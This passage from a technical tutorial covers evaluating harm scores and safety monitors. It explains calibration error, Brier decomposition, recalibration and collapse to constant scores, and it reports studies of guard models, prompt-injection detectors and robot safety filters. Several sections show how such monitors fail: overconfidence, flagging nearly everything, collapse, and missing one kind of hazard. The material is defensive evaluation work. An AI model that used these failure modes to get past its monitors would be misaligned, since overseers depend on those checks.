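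With only ten episodes, the interval tends to be too narrow, and resampling cannot make up for situations missing from the test. The unit of resampling must also be large enough. Five episodes that start from the same position in the same building are variations of one situation and should be drawn together. Mahato and Ren recommend resampling whole episodes, but they add that this cannot fix a test set whose episodes recreate those used for fitting. Fixing such a test set requires new starting positions or seeds.

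### Baselines to beat

A Somers' D of 0.8 with a narrow interval doesn't show that the model learned anything, because one of its inputs may already have had a Somers' D of 0.8.

The raw input is the most important baseline. If a robot has a distance sensor and the label measures nearness to obstacles, the sensor reading with its sign reversed is already a harm score. Rank measures make the comparison easy because the raw reading doesn't have to be converted to the label's scale. The baseline is the input channel that scores best on the training data, and a paired bootstrap on the test data compares it with the model. The step number should be among the candidate channels even if the model never receives it as an input. If the model reaches 0.82 and the sensor 0.80, with an interval for the difference from −0.03 to 0.07, there is no evidence that training improved the order. The comparison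 should also be made on the hazardous cases alone and on pairs within episodes, since the model may improve the order there without a visible change in the overall figure.

Bao and colleagues use a simple baseline, the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, which might be enough on its own to reveal harmful training. In their standard setting, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.911 for their score. Because the baseline is well above chance (0.5), comparing their score only with chance would have exaggerated the score's contribution.

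An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of the order comes from the input and the architecture. Such a network is still a fixed function of its input, so its output will often rise or fall with a strong hazard signal in that input. A single random network is weak evidence, so it is better to test twenty or more and look at the spread of their Somers' D values. The direction of the output is arbitrary, so a value of −0.5 is as notable as one of 0.5. Where the harm score is a small readout fitted to a larger network's activity, as in the OpenVLA monitor, the fair comparison is the same readout fitted to the activity of a randomly initialised copy.

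One way to test the procedure is to retrain the model with the training labels randomly shuffled, then test it on the real labels. Over several repeats, the rank correlation should average about zero. If it consistently doesn't, something other than the training labels is producing the order, such as choosing the best of many training runs by their results on the test set.

Shuffling the test labels instead shows what the existing scores would achieve by chance. The labels of single steps should not be shuffled freely, because that destroys the dependence between neighbouring steps and makes strong chance correlations look rarer than they are. If the episodes have equal length, whole label sequences can be swapped between them. If the correlation stays high after the swap, the score and the label share a pattern common to all episodes, most likely a dependence on the time step.

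## Checking the size of the scores: calibration error and class gaps

Rank correlations ignore the size of the scores, so we also need to check whether the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if the labels average $s$ among all the cases that get the score $s$.

### Calibration for two-valued and graded labels

If the label is either 1 or 0, the average label is a frequency, and a score $S$ is calibrated when

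$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

for every value $s$ that the model outputs. Of the steps that score 0.3, for example, 30% should lie in the window before a failure. For graded labels the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s] = s$$

which includes the two-valued case. A calibrated score has only the meaning of its label, so a score calibrated on discounted failure labels is still not a probability of failure. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, gives a similar warning about text similarity. A similarity score calibrated on human ratings estimates the average rating, and not the probability that a system can safely reuse a stored answer.

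Studies of guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, often define calibration error differently. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. A harm score of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence in "safe". This can hide errors. Suppose 100 texts score 0.9 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.1 and none of them is. The scores are 0.1 too high in both groups. But the model's confidence is always 0.9 and its verdict is right on 180 of the 200 texts, so it is perfectly calibrated by the confidence definition. It is better to compare the harm score itself with the label.

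### Reliability diagrams and binned calibration error

A reliability diagram groups cases by score and plots each group's mean label against its mean score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate scores that are too high. Tacheny drew such diagrams for six text encoders, models that turn sentences into vectors whose angle indicates how similar the sentences are. All six ranked sentence pairs by similarity about equally well (Spearman's rho between 0.81 and 0.86). Yet the pairs that one encoder scored near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76, while the pairs that another scored near 0.8 had an average of 0.19.

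Calibration error, usually abbreviated ECE for "expected calibration error", is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$, $N$ the total, and the bars mark the group's mean score and mean label.

On the ten states from the earlier example, each distinct score can be its own group. For NOISY the groups are:

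| Score | States | Mean label | Distance | Distance × states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 and 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 6 and 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last column adds up to 1.6, so the calibration error is 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.252 for COMPRESSED and 0 for CONSTANT, which scores everything at the mean label, 0.30. Ordering the scorers from best to worst by calibration error gives the reverse of their order by ranking quality.

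Real scores seldom repeat, so grouping cases by exact score can leave only one case in each group. The formula would then give even a well-calibrated model a large error. A model that correctly gives every case a 30% risk would be off by 0.7 on the harmful cases and 0.3 on the others, an average of 0.42. Analysts therefore put similar scores into bins, but the result depends on the bins they choose. With ten bins of equal width, COMPRESSED still has an error of 0.252. With five, all its scores fall in the bin from 0.2 to 0.4, where the mean score and mean label are both 0.30. The error drops to 0 because the overestimates for safe states cancel the underestimates for dangerous ones. Bins with equal numbers of cases are less prone to this problem, and two bins of five states each give COMPRESSED an error of 0.234.

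Narrow bins, by contrast, can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated because each bin holds few cases. If 20 cases each have a true risk of 0.3, the share that turn out harmful differs from 0.3 by about 0.08 on average. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 such cases in ten bins would therefore show a calibration error of about 0.08, because absolute distances cannot cancel between bins. For two-valued labels, one can estimate the error expected from chance alone by drawing an artificial label for each case, which is 1 with probability equal to the case's score, computing the calibration error, and repeating this a few hundred times. An observed error within the range of the simulated errors is not evidence of miscalibration. The simulation treats cases as independent, so it underestimates the chance error when there are many steps per episode.

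### Calibration intercept and slope

A regression of the labels on the scores avoids bins altogether:

$$y \approx a + b\,s$$

A calibrated score has an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close together, and a very large slope is an early sign of collapse. COMPRESSED has a slope of 10 and an intercept of −2.7, and NOISY has a slope of 0.59 and an intercept of 0.12. CONSTANT has no slope, because fitting a line requires at least two different scores.

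The difference between the mean score and the mean label is a better measure of overall bias than the intercept. The intercept is the label that the line predicts for a score of 0, so COMPRESSED's intercept of −2.7 looks like a huge bias even though its mean score equals the mean label.

For two-valued labels, the usual version is a logistic regression on the log-odds of the score:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

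The ideal values are again 0 and 1. When data are scarce, these two numbers are more stable than estimates from ten bins, and they show the direction of the error, which ECE does not. They can miss a bend in the reliability curve, so it is worth drawing the reliability diagram too.

### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a score against two-valued labels. It mixes calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, and some algebra separates the two. Take the $n_k$ cases that share the score $s_k$, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be their mean label. For each case, write the error as $(s_k - \bar{y}_k) + (\bar{y}_k - y_i)$ and square it. The cross terms add up to zero over the group, because deviations from a mean do, which leaves

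$$\sum_{i \in k} (s_k - y_i)^2 = n_k (s_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 + n_k\, \bar{y}_k (1 - \bar{y}_k)$$

The last term is the spread of the labels within the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the total variance of the labels, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, minus the variance between the groups. So

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (s_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

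Reliability is squared miscalibration, so lower is better, and it has nothing to do with the reliability of labels discussed above. Resolution is how far the groups' mean labels differ from the overall mean, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the labels. The split is exact when every group has a single score and only approximate with bins. It also holds for graded labels, with their variance as the uncertainty:

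| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPRESSED | 0.079 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.079 |
| NOISY | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| CONSTANT | 0 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 |

COMPRESSED has all the resolution that the labels allow, and all of its error comes from miscalibration. NOISY has less resolution and less miscalibration. Their squared errors are nearly equal, so this difference was not visible from those alone.

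Suppose one case in ten is harmful and a model gives every case a score of 0.1. Its reliability and resolution are both 0, and the uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.09. If one case in a hundred is harmful and the model gives every case a score of 0.01, its Brier score is 0.0099. So when harm is rare, a low Brier score doesn't by itself show that a model is good. The uncertainty is the figure to compare it with.

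*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows that calibration error can fall sharply while the Brier score changes little. It tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to slip instructions to a language model. Rescaling one detector's probabilities cut its calibration error from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but its Brier score only fell from 0.0116 to 0.0108. The detector already ranked inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC near 0.998, and most of the remaining Brier score was label variance within groups, which this rescaling doesn't change. The detector also flagged 38% of a set of difficult but harmless inputs, both before and after rescaling. A detector with a calibration error of about 1% over a whole test set can therefore still do badly on one kind of input.

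### The other meaning of "calibration gap"

In work on calibration, a calibration gap is the distance between a score and the mean label of the cases that receive it. Some projects use the same words for a difference between classes. Golden (2026), in *SD-004 + SD-005 Encoder Co-Design Specification*, uses "calibration_gap" for how well a grid-world agent's harm evaluator discriminates between kinds of event, and sets a pass mark of 0.05. The natural way to compute it is the mean score in one class minus the mean score in the other, here called the class gap:

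$$G = \bar{s}_{1} - \bar{s}_{0}$$

The class gap measures separation. Adding 0.2 to every score makes a calibrated model miscalibrated but doesn't change the class gap. A constant score equal to the mean label is perfectly calibrated and has a class gap of 0.

For binary labels and a calibrated score, the class gap equals the resolution divided by the uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has a small class gap if the cases are hard to tell apart, so a small gap doesn't show that the scores have the wrong size.

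The class gap alone also doesn't show how good the separation is. The gap between states with a hazard and states without one is 0.5 for NOISY, 0.05 for COMPRESSED and 0 for CONSTANT. COMPRESSED and NOISY both separate the two classes completely, but COMPRESSED does so on a scale one tenth as wide. NOISY's gap matches the gap between the labels, so it looks perfect even though NOISY cannot order the hazardous states.

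What matters is the size of the gap relative to the spread within each class. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{G}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.05 gives an AUROC of about 0.96 if $\sigma$ is 0.02 and 0.53 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. A fixed pass mark of 0.05 would treat a nearly perfect detector and a nearly useless one alike.

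The class gap is related to the "separability gap" in *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), which studies when a language model should decline to answer because its confidence is low. The separability gap at a threshold is the share of correct answers with confidence above it minus the share of wrong answers with confidence above it. The paper proves that declining to answer below the threshold raises accuracy only if this gap is positive. For scores between 0 and 1, the class gap is the average of such separability gaps over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For COMPRESSED, the separability gap between hazardous and safe states is 1 at a threshold of 0.28 but zero at every threshold below 0.27 or above 0.35, so the class gap is 0.05.

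A report of a class gap should include the standard deviation and number of events for each class. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in both classes, 20 harm events and 2,000 ordinary steps, the standard error of the gap is about 0.11 even if the events are independent, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the standard error would be 0.0045 and the same gap would be about eleven standard errors from zero. Harm events are usually the scarcer class, so collecting more ordinary steps barely reduces the standard error. When several events come from one episode, bootstrapping over episodes gives a more reliable interval.

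### Recalibration

If the scores rank cases well but are the wrong size, a simple map from raw scores to labels may be enough to correct them. Fitting the map requires labelled cases that were not used to train the model, and measuring the improvement requires a third set used for neither purpose. All steps from one episode belong in the same set.

| Method | New score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
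| Linear | $a + b\,s$ | A roughly straight reliability curve; results may fall outside 0 to 1 |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(a\,s + b)$ | A roughly S-shaped curve, and cases from both classes |
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(\ell / T)$, with $\ell$ the log-odds of $s$ | Scores that are too extreme or too timid, without a lean to one side |
| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function | Many more cases, spread over the whole range of scores |

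Here $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Linear recalibration fits $a$ and $b$ by least squares. Platt scaling and temperature scaling usually fit their parameters by maximizing the probability of the observed binary labels, though Tacheny fits Platt's curve to graded ratings with squared error. Analysts often apply Platt scaling to a network's log-odds instead of its probabilities, and temperature scaling is then the special case with no intercept.

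Isotonic regression assumes only that the expected label never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and computes the mean label at each distinct score. Wherever a mean is lower than the one before it, it merges the two groups and uses the mean label of the combined group, repeating until no mean is lower than the one before it. The result always has zero calibration error on the cases used for the fit, however poor the model, so measuring calibration requires the separate test cases.

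A strictly increasing map $g$ preserves the order of the scores. If $s_i < s_j$ then $g(s_i) < g(s_j)$, and equal scores stay equal, so Spearman's rho, tau-b, Somers' D and AUROC don't change. This guarantee fails in three cases. A fitted slope can be negative, which reverses the order and usually means that the score ran opposite to the labels. Separate maps for separate rooms or kinds of prompt can change the order between groups. Isotonic regression has flat steps, which turn some differences into ties. In Tacheny's test, these ties changed rho by at most 0.0007.

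On the ten states, a linear fit rescales COMPRESSED's scores to match the labels, which brings the squared error to 0. For the monitor with a threshold of 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.32 without changing the scores would have had the same effect. So recalibration is worth doing mainly when the threshold has a meaning in label units, several models share one threshold, or the scores enter a sum such as a reward.

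The same fit lowers NOISY's squared error only from 0.080 to 0.064. The fitted scores have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but their calibration error is still 0.15 because NOISY's reliability curve is far from straight. Isotonic regression lowers the squared error to 0.038 by mapping a score of 0 to 0 and every other score to 0.5. In effect, it keeps only whether NOISY detects any hazard. A fit to ten cases proves little, but flat steps like this one also occur on large data sets, and a long one is a useful sign that the model cannot order the cases in that range.

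With enough data and scores that already rank pairs well, the choice of calibration method makes little difference to calibration error. Tacheny fitted a sigmoid, a three-parameter curve and isotonic regression to 5,749 rated sentence pairs. On new pairs from the same benchmark, calibration error fell from 0.042–0.359 to 0.013–0.039, and the three methods differed by at most 0.004 for each encoder. The choice did matter at the top of the scale, where no score reached 0.9 after the sigmoid fit, so a threshold of 0.9 accepted nothing. A harm monitor with a high threshold could likewise flag nothing, without any visible error. A later section covers whether a fitted map still holds under new conditions.

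Recalibration also needs scores that differ. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons in writing before its verdict. A single temperature reduced the label-only guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and recalibration cannot rank cases that have the same score. When the threshold had to keep false alarms to 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

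### Calibration of guard models in 2026

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Each general model chose between option A, flag the text, and option B, let it pass. Its harm score is the probability it gave to A relative to B. Hu computed calibration error from the confidence in the chosen option, using ten bins, and got intervals by resampling items 2,000 times. For the recalibration test, Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the error on the other half, over 20 random splits.

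| Model | Calibration error (95% interval) | Temperature | Error after scaling | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 (0.110–0.145) | 5.9 | 0.038 | 19% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 (0.105–0.153) | 2.7 | 0.048 | 10% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 (0.148–0.188) | 6.2 | 0.037 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 (0.175–0.216) | 8.1 | 0.051 | 15% | 26% |
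| Mistral-7B | 0.197 (0.175–0.222) | 5.7 | 0.035 | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 (0.343–0.395) | 9.0 | 0.118 | 85% | 8% |

Every temperature is above 1, so all six models were overconfident. With the intercept held at 0, a temperature of 2.7 corresponds to a logistic slope of 0.37, and a temperature of 9.0 corresponds to a slope of 0.11. At a temperature of 9.0, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Bins with equal numbers of items gave almost the same calibration errors as bins of equal width, so the differences between models don't come from the binning.

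Calibration error is a bad basis for choosing a monitor. OLMo's is practically tied for the lowest, yet OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items. Pooling the benchmarks also makes its calibration error look lower, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. On BeaverTails alone, a benchmark of prompts with answers, its error is 0.446.

Llama's calibration error is still 0.118 after temperature scaling, probably because this method moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it. Llama flags nearly everything, and correcting that bias requires an intercept, which Platt scaling has.

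Hu also reports calibration error separately for harmful and harmless items (0.030 and 0.730 for Llama) and describes the model as nearly perfectly calibrated on the harmful ones. That reading is doubtful, because splitting by the true label creates miscalibration even when the model is perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose a model gives 100 texts a score of 0.7 and 70 of them are harmful, which is perfect calibration. On the harmful texts, its confidence is 0.7 and its accuracy is 1, so the error is 0.3. On the harmless texts, its accuracy is 0, so the error is 0.7. The separate figures therefore mostly reflect which kind of mistake a model makes.

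The models gave a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each verdict. In all six cases, this stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities but worse at identifying which verdicts were wrong. A developer who chose between the two signals by calibration error would have picked the one that ranked verdicts less accurately.

On benchmarks without a documented overlap with their training data, the dedicated guards had a mean calibration error of 0.13, against 0.205 for the general models. ShieldGemma, a guard whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed half of the harmful items. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve data sets, including versions of three of the four that Hu used, and mostly found larger errors. The lowest average error of any guard was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers.

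Among guards too, better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, whereas most guards predict the label directly. The guard's average calibration error was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. But the largest Qwen3Guard ranked slightly better, with an average AUPRC of 94.1 against 92.7.

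Half the texts in Hu's benchmark are harmful by design, which is not true of real traffic. If a score of 0.9 is calibrated on such a balanced set, the odds that a text with that score is harmful are 9 to 1. If only 1% of texts are harmful and the scores within each class are distributed as before, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and about 8% of the texts with that score are harmful. A temperature fitted on a balanced benchmark does not correct for this, so the recalibration set should have the same rate of harm as the traffic to be monitored, or the analyst should adjust the odds for the difference.

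## Detecting collapse to a constant score

A model has collapsed when it gives nearly the same score to every case. This can happen even when the code has no bugs. If a network trained with squared error learns nothing useful from its input, its loss is lowest when it outputs the mean label every time. *REFINE* (2026), which presents a method for learning compact descriptions of trajectories, calls this mean collapse. With a constant score, the earlier formula for squared error reduces to the squared bias plus the variance of the labels, and outputting the mean label makes the bias zero.

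A model can give a narrow range of scores without having collapsed. COMPRESSED does, and it orders every state correctly. Even a perfect model's scores should vary less than the labels, so the analyst needs to know how much narrowing to expect.

### How much a good score should shrink

Suppose a robot's camera cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one. Half the cases with a particular image have the label 0.8, and half have 0.2. The calibrated score for that image is 0.5, so the scores don't distinguish wet floors from dry ones either. The same happens whenever the input doesn't fully determine the label, which is nearly always.

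The right amount of shrinkage follows from the calibration slope $b$, the slope of the regression of labels on scores. Let $r$ be the Pearson correlation between scores and labels. Let $q$ be the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by that of the labels. Then

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s,y)}{\mathrm{var}(s)} = \frac{r\,\mathrm{sd}(s)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)}{\mathrm{sd}(s)^2} = \frac{r}{q}$$

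A calibrated score has a slope of 1, so its spread ratio $q$ equals its correlation $r$. If the correlation is 0.6, for example, the spread ratio should also be 0.6. A score with $q = r$ can still be miscalibrated, because its mean can be wrong or its reliability curve bent.

The same two numbers determine the squared error, apart from the overall bias:

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{var}(y)} = (1 - r^2) + (q - r)^2 + \frac{(\bar{s} - \bar{y})^2}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

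Linear recalibration can remove the last two terms but not the first. Murphy and Epstein split the error of weather forecasts in a similar way in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*. They conclude that the squared correlation measures potential rather than actual skill.

| Score | $r$ | $q$ | Slope | Squared error ÷ label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPRESSED | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.81 |
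| NOISY | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Calibrated, with a correlation of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.64 |
| The same score, stretched to the labels' spread | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| CONSTANT | undefined | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |

Stretching a calibrated score to match the labels' spread raises the error here from 0.64 to 0.80.

The slope alone cannot detect collapse. A model with a correlation of 0.05 and a spread ratio of 0.05 has a perfect slope of 1 even though it has learned almost nothing. When the spread ratio is low but the correlation is high, the scores are compressed and only need rescaling. If both are low, rescaling would mostly amplify noise.

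Noise in the labels also lowers the spread ratio that a perfect model would have. In the earlier example with sampled continuations, labels from a single continuation limited the correlation to 0.58, so a perfect model's spread ratio would also be only 0.58. With labels from sixteen continuations, it would be 0.94.

### A first check for every seed

The check for collapse comes first in an audit, because rank correlations and recalibration are pointless if the score is constant. It uses held-out cases and looks separately at each seed, meaning each training run from a different random starting point. Four numbers are enough: the standard deviation of the scores, the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, the number of distinct values, and the squared error divided by that of a baseline which always outputs the mean label of the training set. On the ten states, with a training mean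 of 0.30, they are:

| | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Distinct values | Error ÷ baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.313 | 0.80 | 5 | – |
| COMPRESSED | 0.031 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.81 |
| NOISY | 0.313 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.82 |
| CONSTANT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

A model that outputs 1 for a random 1% of cases and 0 for the rest is constant for practical purposes, but its scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The percentile range excludes such outliers, but if only 2% of cases are hazardous, it also excludes every case that a perfect model flags, so it needs to be compared with the same range for the labels.

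Counting the distinct scores reveals rounding and outputs stuck at a limit. The count should use the precision at which the system stores the scores. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, numbers near 0.3 are about 0.00024 apart, so if a model's scores are squeezed into a very narrow range, saving them can round different scores to the same value and lose their ranking.

The error ratio measures what forecasters call skill. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to checking forecasts, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one. Harm scores must have lower error than the mean label, just as a forward model that predicts the next state must have lower error than a copy of its input. The mean must come from the training set, because the model had no access to the test set's mean. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove collapse, because scores with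 a large bias can have higher error than a constant and still rank every item correctly.

There is no natural boundary between strong compression and collapse. A practical test is to score the same state several times with ordinary sensor noise. If the repeated scores differ as much as the scores of different states, the system cannot use the differences that remain between states.

Averaging over seeds can hide a collapse. Suppose three of five runs reach a correlation of 0.8 and the other two collapse to a constant score. A constant has no defined correlation, and some software skips undefined values when it computes a mean, as Python's pandas library does by default, so the average is still 0.8. Counting the collapsed runs as zero would give 0.48, which doesn't describe any of the runs. It is better to report that two of the five runs collapsed and the others reached 0.8. With only five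 runs, the 95% interval for the rate of collapse is about 5% to 85%, so a team that retrains its model regularly needs more seeds to estimate how often it will collapse.

Pooling scores across runs can also hide collapse. If three runs collapse to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their pooled scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, though none of the runs responds to its input. In the earlier example, an ensemble that averages all five runs gives the same order as an average of the three working runs, with three fifths of the spread, so the collapse looks like mild compression.

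### Scarce hazards and saturated outputs

Collapsed scores look similar whatever the cause, so finding the cause takes further tests. One possible cause is that nearly all the labels are zero. If 1% of training cases are hazardous, 53% of random batches of 64 cases contain no hazards, and a constant score of 0.01 has a very small squared error. The network may then converge to that constant before it learns what the hazards have in common.

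You can test for this by training a fresh copy of the network on a small balanced set, say 200 hazardous and 200 safe cases, and measuring how well it ranks new cases. If the AUROC on the new cases is well above 0.5, the input and the network are adequate, and scarcity is the likely cause. A good fit to the 400 training cases is weak evidence, because a large network can memorise them.

Saturation is a different problem. Many networks compute a log-odds value $\ell$ and turn it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. With squared error, the gradient that corrects $\ell$ is

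$$2(s - y)\,s\,(1 - s)$$

If $\ell$ has drifted to −10, the score is 0.000045. For a hazard with label 1, the gradient is then only about −0.00009, so training barely corrects even a complete miss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for binary labels, avoids this problem because its gradient is $s - y$, which is nearly −1 here.

Inspecting $\ell$ can distinguish saturation from collapse to a constant. If $\ell$ varies between −12 and −8 while the scores all round to zero, the output has saturated, and ranking the cases by $\ell$ may recover a usable order without retraining. If the model has collapsed to a mean label of 0.01, $\ell$ will be about −4.6 for every case. If the network clips its outputs at zero, the values before clipping should be inspected in the same way. Saturation can also leave two values instead of one, as with the reasoning guard that put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one.

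### Inputs that lack the information

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies what happens when a sensor doesn't show the danger. In its cooking experiment, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax gets hotter than 72°C. Kim et al. trained two world models, which are networks that encode observations and predict how they will change. One received ordinary camera images and the other also received infrared images. They then trained a safety filter on each model. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed in 85% of its trials.

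Their diagnostic is mutual information, the amount by which an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about a safety label $Y$:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once $X$ is known. The second term is hard to compute, so Kim and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the information. They fit a linear probe (a logistic regression on the encoder's output), calibrate it with temperature scaling, and subtract its cross-entropy on new cases from $H(Y)$. Dividing the result by $H(Y)$ gives 0 for a probe that always outputs the base rate and 1 for one that is always certain and correct. This is the earlier comparison with a constant baseline, but with logarithmic loss instead of squared error.

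| Encoded input | Mutual information ÷ $H(Y)$ | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |

Infrared was bound to do well because the labels came from the brightness of the infrared image, so the camera's result is more informative. The camera reached an accuracy of 0.870 but, measured by mutual information, removed less than a quarter of the uncertainty about the labels. Kim and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate how well a sensor detects danger.

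Their own data strongly support this. In a test where the world models predicted 16 steps ahead on the wax task, about 90% of the cases were safe. The camera model classified 83% of them correctly, fewer than a model that always answers "safe" would. Its F1 score for the safe class, which combines precision and recall, was 0.899, whereas always answering "safe" would have scored 0.947.

The advantage of mutual information over balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe cases and on unsafe ones, is less clear. Either measure would have exposed the problem. When balanced accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0 instead of 0.5, it is 0.25 for the camera and 0.97 for infrared, a wider gap than in mutual information.

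An analyst should measure information about the label that the score has to predict, such as a spill within the next 16 steps, and not about harm that has already happened. In a second task, the arm must tilt an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice, without spilling any. The camera has a normalised mutual information of 0.962 with the current label, because spilled rice is easy to see. Yet in 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with an added touch sensor did so for only one.

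### Encoders that drift or discard information

The probe reads the encoder's output and not the raw image, so a low value could mean either that the image lacks the information or that the encoder has dropped it. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) offers a hypothesis for how an encoder could drop information. While a network learns to predict a mean, it may eliminate differences between inputs that don't affect that mean, even if another task needs them. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) uses "collapse" for a related narrowing of a network's features towards what its target requires. This collapse can occur in a model that predicts very well, but it could make a harm score harder to read from the same features.

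An encoder can also drift. If its training continues after the harm readout is finished, the readout receives features that no longer mean what they did. The following steps separate the possibilities:

1. Restore the encoder from the time when the readout was trained. If the spread of the scores returns, the encoder has drifted.
2. Otherwise, fit a new readout to the current encoder's output. If this works, the old readout was at fault.
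3. If it fails, train a small network on the raw input. Success means that the encoder discarded the information. Failure suggests that the input lacks it, though another network might still find it.

A simulator allows a sharper test. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a planner pushing a ball through a maze with a movable block. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two camera images, and only the images show the block. They made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same planned push but the block in different places, so that the push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other.

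A classifier that read the world model's latent (the encoder's output) gave the two scenes in each pair scores that differed by at most 0.00016. With the threshold set to accept about 2% of hazardous actions, it refused both pushes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. The fault was in the encoder, since the two latents in a pair were nearly identical although the images were not.

The classifier's scores varied with the ball and the walls but not with the block, so none of the four numbers in the first check would reveal this. The filter also met its overall target, missing 1.8% of all hazards, but it missed 15.3% of those caused by the block. When an agent faces several kinds of hazard, the check for collapse should therefore include pairs that differ in only one of them.

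### Balanced sampling and the base-rate correction

If the collapse happened because hazardous cases were scarce, the obvious fix is to train on equal numbers of hazardous and safe cases. Undersampling does this by discarding safe cases, and oversampling does it by repeating hazardous ones. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial hazardous cases by interpolating between similar real ones.

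Balancing seems to do more harm than good for models that have not collapsed. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained medical risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, while the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The best case for balancing was a model of low blood sugar in intensive care, with 1.85% positives. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118. All the original models could already rank patients, with an AUROC of at least 0.70, so the study doesn't show whether balancing can fix a collapsed model. The results do suggest developers should not use balancing as a precaution.

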